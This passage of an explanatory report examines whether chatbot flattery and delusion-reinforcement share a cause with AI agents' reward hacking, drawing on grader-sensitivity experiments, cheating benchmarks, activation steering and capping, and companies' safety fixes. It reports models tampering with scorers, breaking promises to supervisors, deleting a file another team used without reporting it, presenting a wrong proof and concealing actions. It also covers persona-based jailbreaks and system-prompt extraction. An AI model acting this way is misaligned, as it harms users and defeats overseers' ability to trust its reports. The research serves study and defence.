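where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%.

The researchers applied the method to four snapshots from one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. The most striking results came from a version of the experiment about honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. An early snapshot did so 40%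 and 24% of the time. The description of the grader thus changed the odds of a broken promise 68-fold late in training, but only twofold early on.

The same experiment contains evidence against a simple shared cause. Højmark and colleagues also compared the influence of users with that of OpenAI's leadership, and each with that of an invented EU law that served as a control. These gaps changed little during the run. If reinforcement learning had taught o3 to please whoever was around, users' influence should have grown too. Instead, the grader's influence grew, including relative to that of users. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may be guided by users' satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders in agentic tasks. If so, similar training pressure produces a different habit in each setting, and correcting one could leave the other unchanged.

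To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the versions trained to please graders and leadership on all four coding tests, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader on three of them. They think this version had learned its intended goal least well, and that the original model already leaned towards graders. Either way, training the model to please users did not consistently make it put users first when writing code.

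Two open models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks became more sensitive to graders. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, which suggests that the effect varies a great deal between models.

Reward-seeking may be absent in some models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training is probably much lighter than o3's, so the result does not refute the original finding. It does mean that such training need not produce reward-seeking.

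### When an unrewarded trait spreads

A trait can become more common in training without earning any reward itself. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checked it on several models and training set-ups. The basic idea resembles a rule that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. For a small training step,

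change in how common a trait is ≈ step size × covariance between the trait and the score.

When a reply either has the trait or lacks it, and a share p of replies have it, the covariance is

p × (1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it).

In the medication example, p is 0.1. When w is 0.3, the validating reply scores 0.04 higher, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.0036 and validation becomes more common. When w is 0.2, the covariance is −0.0036 and validation becomes less common. If the model never produced a validating reply, p would be zero and training would have no validating replies to reinforce.

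*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the rule in a toy system where the researchers rewarded only the quality of an action. They varied how strongly an unrelated trait correlated with quality. The trait increased when it accompanied good actions and decreased when it accompanied bad ones, closely following the predicted curve.

A developer could use the rule to check whether flattery in the crisis cases shares a cause with cheating on programming exercises. Flattering the user probably doesn't make a reply more likely to pass the tests in those exercises, so the covariance between flattery and reward is close to zero and the exercises should not make flattery more common. Cheating and flattery would rise together only if both came from one habit, such as reasoning about what the scorer will reward, and that habit raised scores in the exercises.

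Varied training may favour a habit of guessing what the grader wants, because that works on almost every kind of test, while a trick for one kind is useless on another. This hypothesis came from *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, and van der Weij and colleagues' framework makes the same prediction for a fixed amount of computing. The leading developers train one model on conversations, mathematics, programming and much else, so their models would be most at risk. So far the hypothesis rests mainly on mathematics, and Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 fit it only in part, since the late snapshots favoured graders but not users.

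### Reasons to doubt a shared cause

Flattery and reward hacking can come from different kinds of grader. A person who gives a thumbs-up may be lonely, manic or in a hurry, while a programming test is graded by code. OpenAI could remove the thumbs-up signal without changing any programming exercise, and a developer could close a loophole in its tests without changing how its model talks to people. This is a good reason to think the two faults need separate repairs, but a weaker reason to think they have nothing in common. Developers increasingly use language models to grade work that no simple program can check, and confident writing can fool those models much as it can fool people. The booking chatbot also shows that training on human approval can produce wrong behaviour even when a task has a definite right answer.

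Transfer rates may be small. In Denison and colleagues' experiment, models very rarely went from gaming early tasks to tampering with the reward. Training to cheat raised the shift towards the grader by only 13 points in Kimi K2.5, against 53 in gpt-oss-120b. Even a rare fault matters in any agent that performs millions of tasks, whether or not its underlying model flatters users. To estimate how much a chatbot's flattery should increase concern about an agent built from the same model, researchers would need to measure transfer from flattery in particular, at the strength that appears in products.

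Some of these behaviours may not come from reward. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports work on Google's Gemini suggesting that many safety-relevant behaviours come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model imitates example replies, often written by another model. When the team removed the examples that showed an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour frequently came back, apparently inherited from the model that had written the remaining examples. A flattering model could therefore pass its flattery on to a successor that was never trained on thumbs-up ratings. That would still be an unintended training failure, which fits the alignment view, but it would have little to do with gaming a score.

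Flattery may also be compliance, in which a model trained to follow instructions gives users the agreement they want. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared models' answers with and without two weeks of conversation history from 38 users. A stored profile of the user raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's excessive agreement by 45%, with no retraining. Llama 4 Scout agreed 15% more even when the added context was synthetic. OpenAI also suspects that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Memory is a product feature that a company can switch off, so the study's results favour the product-safety view. But training determines how a model responds to the added context, and the same context could just as well have prompted a careful reply.

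Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, used a language model to play a mistaken and persistent user for up to 25 turns. All seven models gave in more often as the conversation grew longer. Where the model's written reasoning was available, it often still contained the correct position while the reply conceded the point. That rules out ignorance in those cases and fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that chatbots seem to know better. It does not show whether the models had learned to win approval or to defer. Of all the tactics, emotional appeals were most strongly linked to giving in, and a person in crisis makes such appeals without intending them as a tactic. Long conversations can also cause persona drift, which would be a different mechanism.

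Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train two copies of a chatbot on invented documents, one set describing graders who reward candour with distressed users and the other describing graders who reward agreement. In each set, users would prefer the opposite of what the graders reward. Researchers would then give both copies the same conversations. If the copies behaved alike and gave users what they wanted, compliance would be the better explanation. If they followed the graders, flattery and cheating would look much more like one habit.

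### Do developers whose agents cheat also have chatbots that feed delusions?

If the shared cause is strong, companies whose agents cheat often should also have chatbots that encourage delusions. The data for a first comparison appeared in December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks counts how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

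The table sets some of the results beside the *DelusionEval* replays, in which models continued real delusional conversations.

| Developer | Agents' cheating rate (Gray Swan) | Replies with delusional content (*DelusionEval*) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | GPT-5.4 15.6%, GPT-5.4 Mini 11.2% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 56.0% |

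Google's models do worse on both measures, as a shared cause would predict, but any two developers would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests half the time. xAI is a possible third case. InternetUA reports that its Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The older Grok 4.20 often helped users with violent plans in the replays. Even if all three developers ranked in the same order on both tests, there would be a one in six chance of that happening with unrelated tests.

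No model appears in both columns, and a developer's models can behave very differently from one generation to the next, as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Cheating rates among Google's models run from 8.0% to 62.8%, a much wider range than the gap between its best model and OpenAI's. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how its models behave. A correlation between the columns could also arise without any link in training, because a company that spends more on safety would probably do better on both tests.

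One model, GPT-5.4, has results for both behaviours, although its cheating was measured with a different test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), the highest rate of the five, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. In the replays, GPT-5.4 produced less than a third as much delusional content as GPT-4o and discouraged self-harm far more often. OpenAI had apparently made its model much safer for people in crisis without stopping it from cheating on tasks. This is evidence against a tight link between the two behaviours, but it comes from only one model, and there is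 no GPT-4o cheating rate on the same tasks to compare it with.

The two cheating tests rank the developers differently. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's, at 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In Gray Swan's, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests used different model versions and different tasks, and either could explain the reversal.

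A better comparison would be to replay the delusional conversations to each of the 20 models that Gray Swan has scored for cheating. Gray Swan also runs a sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. With 20 independent models, a correlation above about 0.44 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But several of the 20 come from the same companies and share much of their training, so they would count as fewer than 20 independent observations.

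## What measurements inside models show about emotional conversations

Anyone with a model's weights can record the numbers it computes as it produces each word. If reinforcing a user's delusions and obeying a malicious request have a common cause, it might be detectable in those numbers even when the replies look nothing alike.

### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space match ideas that people can name, so moving the point along one of them makes the model's text, for example, more formal or more agreeable. To find the direction for a property, researchers average the activations over many replies that have it and subtract the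 average over many replies that lack it.

The projection measures how far an activation lies along a direction. Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives its value. For example, an activation with only two numbers, (2, 1), has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied this method to character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of a trait. Software uses the description to generate contrasting replies, then takes the difference between the model's average activations for each set. Developers can then monitor a trait such as sycophancy by projecting the model's activations onto its vector. They can also add the vector to the activations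 to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. This is known as steering, and it does not change the model's weights.

### Mapping the assistant character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from single traits to whole characters, using three open models: Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

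The researchers first listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They used another model to check whether each reply played the part, and dropped those that did not. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role, and did the same for the model in its ordinary assistant character.

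Next they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, using a standard method, principal component analysis. In all three models, evaluators, reviewers and consultants sat at one end of this direction, and ghosts, bards and leviathans at the other. The roles' positions correlated at above 0.92 between every pair of models. The ordinary assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply:

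Assistant Axis = average activation as the ordinary assistant − average activation over all fully played roles.

A high projection on this axis means that the model is working much as it does in its default character. Some of this structure exists before post-training. When the researchers steered base models, which have had only pretraining, towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described their job as a therapist's or consultant's and less often as a religious calling. So post-training seems to select a character from material the model learned in pretraining.

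Steering the finished models the other way made them more likely to take on other identities. Qwen invented birthplaces and years of professional experience. With strong enough steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the prompt. This somewhat resembles the talk of awakening in some of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected. But most of those logs came from GPT-4o, and outsiders can't check whether the same thing was happening inside it because OpenAI has not released its weights.

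The axis is far from a complete description of what a model is doing. All the role directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies.

### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. Three frontier models played the user, in case one had odd habits. Each pairing of a tested model and a simulated user had 100 conversations per domain, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

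The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well away from it with all three simulated users. None of the users was trying to break the models' safety training.

To find out what moved the models, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into numbers that capture their meaning and used them to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), which is high for a prediction from one message. The messages were poor predictors of how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10).

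The models' internal states stayed stable when users asked for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation. They shifted when users pressed the model about its inner experience or made emotional disclosures. One of these disclosures, from a user whose hands had shaken badly in a pottery class, contains nothing a crisis filter would flag.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position, which makes "drift" a slightly misleading word. This seems to conflict with evidence from OpenAI and the *DelusionEval* replays that safeguards weaken over long conversations, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A person's fifteenth message in a painful conversation is usually more intimate than the first, so the latest message reflects much of the history. Sending the same late message with and without the earlier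 conversation would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history. Fifteen turns is also very short compared with the thousands of chats in Adam Raine's case.

### From position to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a model behaves worse after leaving the assistant region. In the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 roles and an innocent question, and recorded its position on the axis. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as one about running a ransomware attack. The further the model was from the assistant end after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

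Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Much of the rest must depend on which character the model has moved towards. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a high projection was fairly reassuring, at least for this kind of question. A low projection is a warning sign, but models with low projections often gave harmless answers. The correlation comes from assigned roles and requests for things like ransomware, so we can't assume it holds when a model gradually stops advising a grieving user and starts agreeing with them.

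In one case study by Lu and colleagues, a simulated user came to believe that they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user pushed back and mentioned that their family was worried. By then Qwen's projection had fallen, and it told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience talked of cutting off all contact with other people. Qwen promised to stay with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

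The most serious case involved Llama and a simulated user in emotional distress. As the user grew attached, Llama first answered with a stock statement about its purpose as an assistant, but later claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like them. Llama's projection fell slowly over the conversation. The user wrote that they no longer wanted to talk to anybody else, and finally that they wanted to leave the world behind. The user's wording was indirect, as Sewell Setzer's last message had been. Llama endorsed the idea as an escape from pain and did not treat the message as an emergency.

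### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the movement. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor under the projection and acts only when the model falls below it. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection, τ is the floor, and min takes the smaller of the two numbers.

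If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, then 2 − 5 = −3. This is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −3 × v, which means adding 3 × v. The earlier activation, (2, 1), becomes (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). Its projection is now 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5, which equals the floor. Only the part of the activation along the axis changes. If the projection were 7, then 7 − 5 = 2, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation would stay the same.

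The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, close to the ordinary assistant's average. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that gave the model a persona to get around its safety training. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

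A lot of harm would remain under either figure. Without any intervention, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so about a quarter to a third would still work after a 60% cut. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose the best based on its results on these prompts, so the gain might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

The evidence on safety in emotional conversations comes from the case studies, not the 60% figure. The researchers replayed these conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. Qwen then responded to the claims about AI consciousness with measured doubt. Llama suggested that the user also seek contact with other people, and it identified the suicidal message as a sign of serious distress. These are a few selected conversations with simulated users. A real person might have responded differently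 to the better replies, which a replay with fixed messages can't capture.

### Does restoring the projection restore the behaviour?

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift in real work rather than simulated conversations. They took a 1,242-turn coding session donated by a developer, copied it at 12 points, and asked 23 models unrelated questions at each point, such as their favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, models often reply that they have no preferences, but after the session many picked Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

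This study measured changes in models' manner, such as saying they like Python, rather than harm. It still qualifies Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character, because their conversations stopped at 15 turns. In many models the change also came early in the session and did not grow as the session went on.

Ding and colleagues then steered Qwen 3 32B back along Lu and colleagues' axis. The projection recovered as they steered harder, but the answers did not become more assistant-like and, if anything, scored slightly worse. This does not directly test capping, because Ding and colleagues added a fixed vector at one middle layer, whereas the cap works at eight later layers and only when needed. But it means a developer who watched only the projection could believe a model had returned to normal when its behaviour had not.

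A much cruder method did work. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected style of answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Placebo exchanges suggested that part of the benefit came from a general reset rather than the reminder itself. A company can add such an exchange without looking inside the model.

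*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the link with emotion. The study examined two much smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many separate features that are easier to interpret. In Gemma, it found a feature that is active when the model tells stories or fully inhabits a character. The feature was active in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant replies, but in 23% of replies when users expressed stress and 16.2% when they expressed anger. In those replies Gemma sometimes wrote theatrically and added stage directions, and suppressing the feature restored its normal manner.

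Two different methods showed that strong emotion in a user can push an assistant out of its usual character, but the feature stayed off for most stressed users. Gemma switched at once, while Llama changed over several turns, so whether a conversation's length matters may depend on the model.

### Flattery within the assistant character

Capping assumes that the ordinary assistant is a safe place to return to. For flattery that is doubtful.

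In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave two of the same models philosophical questions on which the user had already stated an opinion. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's opinion should have matched it about half the time. In their default characters, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time.

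They then reused Lu and colleagues' role vectors, each of which points from the default assistant towards a role. Steering towards Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate reduced sycophancy. On average, the reduction was 68% as large in Gemma, and 98% as large in Qwen, as with a vector built from examples of sycophancy. Qwen also became less sycophantic when steered equally far in random directions, so part of its improvement may have little to do with the roles. Even so, moving away from the default assistant towards these roles made both models less sycophantic. A cap that holds a model at its typical assistant position would leave its everyday sycophancy unchanged.

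Other measurements gave similar results. Danilov and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma validate the user's emotions. It was active in at least 99.5% of replies, both in the default assistant and in each of four assigned characters. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that about 85% of the nearest neighbours of a model's neutral state were examples of a conflict-avoiding kind of sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) is a caution about the method, because it found no single direction in either model that could be used to control whether the model gives in to pushback.

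A conversation like Allan Brooks's may therefore involve two faults. The first is mild, constant agreement, which belongs to the assistant character and probably comes from training on approval. The second is a shift into a character that claims to be conscious or in love. The first fault alone could badly harm someone whose chatbot politely agrees with every step of an impossible theory. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) suggests that this fault also gets worse when a model has information about the user's emotional state.

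### Emotion and cheating

Anthropic's research on emotions covers agents under pressure as well as conversation. Peiris (2026) reviews and criticises it in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. Anthropic researchers had a model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the stories to derive directions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the direction for desperation made the model cheat more on its tasks, though its writing showed no sign of desperation. Pushing the model away from calm also increased cheating, but its writing became agitated and it wrote openly that it would cheat.

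Anthropic later took similar measurements on Claude Mythos Preview. The desperation signal rose while the model was failing at a task and dropped once it found a way to finish, even by cheating. In one episode, the model was asked to prove something unprovable. It settled on a trivial trick, and signals for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented a wrong proof.

Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, doubts that the emotions drive the behaviour. In Peiris's view, the model represents the situation it is in, such as running out of options or having found a way through, and the emotion directions pick this up because people describe such situations in emotional words. The direction would then be like a thermometer, which tracks a fever without causing it. However, adding the direction changed the model's behaviour, whereas heating a thermometer would not change the patient's temperature. Peiris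 answers that steering with a proxy works only while the proxy and the real cause stay correlated.

There are signs of such a separation. In another set of tests, directions for positive emotions made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions and negative ones made it less likely, so keeping a model cheerful is not a general solution. Peiris proposes applying the emotion measurements to the episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, for which Anthropic reported results only from other tools. If the emotion signals did not change during those episodes, a monitor based on them would miss the deception.

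The same emotion directions respond whether the situation belongs to the model, a fictional character or the user, so a desperate user might raise the same signal that precedes cheating in an agent. That would link the crisis cases to cheating much more closely than a shared flaw in scoring would. But this is conjecture, because the results Peiris discusses come from models struggling with tasks, not from models talking to people in despair.

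### One cause or several

The best evidence here for the alignment view is that one intervention helped with two problems. Lu and colleagues tuned capping on jailbreaks, in which a user deliberately seeks harmful answers, and it also improved conversations in which simulated users were only lonely or deluded. A product-safety account gives no particular reason to expect this. The result would suggest that post-training leaves a model only loosely attached to the character its developers wanted, and that both malicious and distressed users can move it away from that character.

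The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the simulated users and the tested models resemble real ones. A language model that imitates distress may write more fluently, or escalate more neatly, than the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied. Lu and colleagues tested three models, none of them frontier models, without step-by-step reasoning. Leading developers have also changed their models a great deal since, as the fall in delusional content between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 shows. Only the companies can say whether their current assistants still move along such an axis.

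The case for extending the result to agents is weaker. Coding was one of the two domains that kept models in character, yet agents cheat when coding. If a model can rewrite its tests while staying at the assistant end, then persona drift explains the delusions but not reward hacking. Recording the projection while a model cheats would settle this for the open models and take little effort.

Capping also suits the product-safety view because it is an engineering fix that reduces capability only a little, and a company could install it without solving any deeper problem. But it doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. Like a guardrail, it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model would have the same disposition as before if capping were removed. Unlike a guardrail, it works inside the model's computation instead of checking messages on the way in or out.

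Capping would be hardest to use on companion chatbots, where the first widely reported deaths occurred. Character.AI and Chai sell characters, and their system prompts deliberately move the model away from the ordinary assistant. Setzer's chatbot played Daenerys Targaryen because somebody had instructed it to, not because it had drifted into the role. A limit strict enough to prevent harm might also spoil the role-play that customers want. However, Lu and colleagues' capped Qwen still played an assigned role, as an information broker dealing in insider trading, while refusing the unethical requests or steering them towards legal alternatives, so it may be possible to prevent harm and preserve role-play. Neither company has published a test of capping on a companion.

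## What trials of filters and retraining show

Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on open models, not on a product in use. The companies have meanwhile tried other fixes on hundreds of millions of people, either adding guardrails or retraining the model to change its disposition. People who see the harms as product defects and people who see them as evidence about alignment disagree about whether guardrails will be enough.

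### The guardrails and where they fail

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the month the Raines sued, lists ChatGPT's safeguards at the time. They included classifiers, programs that score text for danger so that the software can block replies whose scores pass a threshold. OpenAI admitted that harmful replies had sometimes got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious they were. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also block more harmless replies, and it wouldn't help with dangers that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with them.

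Crisis-line messages give suicidal users a number to call, such as 988 in the United States. Chai added the message beneath the conversation. OpenAI instead trained ChatGPT to write it, so the referral depends on the model's disposition and can become less reliable if that disposition weakens. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT may suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. A referral may also do little if the rest of the conversation undermines it. OpenAI says its chatbot pointed Raine to help many times, and Google says the same of its chatbot and Gavalas.

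Another guardrail switches the conversation to a different model. OpenAI announced that when its system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The switch depends on detecting distress, so it can miss the same subtle messages as a filter. It helps only if the second model does better, and extra reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4 in the *DelusionEval* replays.

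During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests a break. OpenAI gave no figures on how many people take one, and a user who feels close to a great discovery can ignore the suggestion. A session limit would end the conversation whether or not the user agreed. This would address a known weakness, since GPT-5.4's replies got worse as the conversation grew in Moore and colleagues' replays. But a limit could cut off a suicidal person who is asking for help. The user could also open a new chat immediately, with ChatGPT's memory carrying over notes from the old one.

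In August 2025 OpenAI was also considering letting users name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could reach in severe cases. Unlike a filter, such an alert would bring in someone who knows the user. But the user has to opt in before the crisis, and may by then have cut off the person they would have named. The system must also notice the crisis, and in the tests of ChatGPT for Teens no parent received an alert. OpenAI's human reviewers looked at threats to other people rather than self-harm, and OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

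OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a guardrail for danger that builds up slowly. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if a serious concern arises. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context, so the fix is partly a change to the model. Safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by 50%. Across separate conversations, they rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% rise could mean an increase from 40% to 60% of replies or from 60% to 90%. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would probably not have helped Allan Brooks, whose delusion was about mathematics.

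### From a new instruction to a new reward

A system prompt is halfway between a guardrail and retraining, since it changes what the model writes instead of blocking it but leaves the weights alone. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's prompt before it withdrew the flattering update. A user known as Pliny, who gets chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, obtained both versions, and the programmer Simon Willison discussed the changes in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI called the new wording an "antidote".

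According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than post-training does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that developers who instruct a model not to flatter people might only teach it not to do so "when it'll be obvious".

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward by scoring replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the scores as a training signal. In the earlier medication example, this would lower the validating reply's total, so user approval would need a larger weight for that reply to win. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on these scores when they discuss a fall "from 14.5% to under 6%". In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users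 and 75% less common for paying users.

If the grader that supplied the reward also scored the tests, part of this fall could come from flattery that the grader fails to detect. Meta had a similar problem when its reward model scored version 12 of its companion too highly. Independent human graders later found that GPT-5 was about half as sycophantic as GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app.

In the same release, OpenAI used a different fix for models that misreport their work. It gave the reasoning model tasks that nobody could complete, such as coding without the necessary access, and rewarded it for admitting failure. The rate of deceptive replies in coding tests fell from 47% for the earlier model o3 to 17%. In tests with the browsing tools disabled, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. OpenAI treated flattery and false reports as separate faults that needed different training, but these figures can't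 show whether either kind of training would have reduced both.

### Retraining with clinicians

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model gave poor replies in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. On a harder test that OpenAI wrote later, the same version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 27% of the time.

OpenAI then retrained it with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, rated the model's answers and advised on its policies. The company also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in each type of conversation. It released the new version on 3 October and published these results later that month.

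| Type of conversation | Replies as intended in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in poor replies in real traffic | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 80% | 42% |

The automated tests show a larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings do. In the first row, the share of poor replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, whereas clinicians comparing the new model with GPT-4o saw a drop of 39%. If GPT-4o gave a hypothetical 50 poor replies in 100 difficult conversations, a 39% drop would leave about 30. OpenAI considered GPT-4o worse than the August GPT-5, the baseline for the automated tests, so the clinicians' figure should be the larger one. The two sets of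 conversations differ, which may explain some of the gap. Clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the new tests used cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This also favours the new model, because such tests can show that developers have corrected the old models' mistakes but will include few cases that reveal mistakes only the new model makes.

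OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. Its published example is about users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Withholding instructions is probably easier than noticing, hundreds of messages into a conversation, that a user has stopped talking to their family. The result therefore doesn't contradict the *DelusionEval* finding that GPT-5.4, a later model, still got worse as conversations grew longer.

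### The ChatGPT app and the bare model

Researchers usually test a model through an API, a software connection that leaves out much of what surrounds the model in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the API and the app give the same results. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could slip into delusions, in 14 scenarios of 20 exchanges each. The researchers ran every scenario on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for 56 conversations in all. For the app, research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply, rating the strength of each harmful or helpful behaviour from 1 to 3. The table shows the average scores.

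| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
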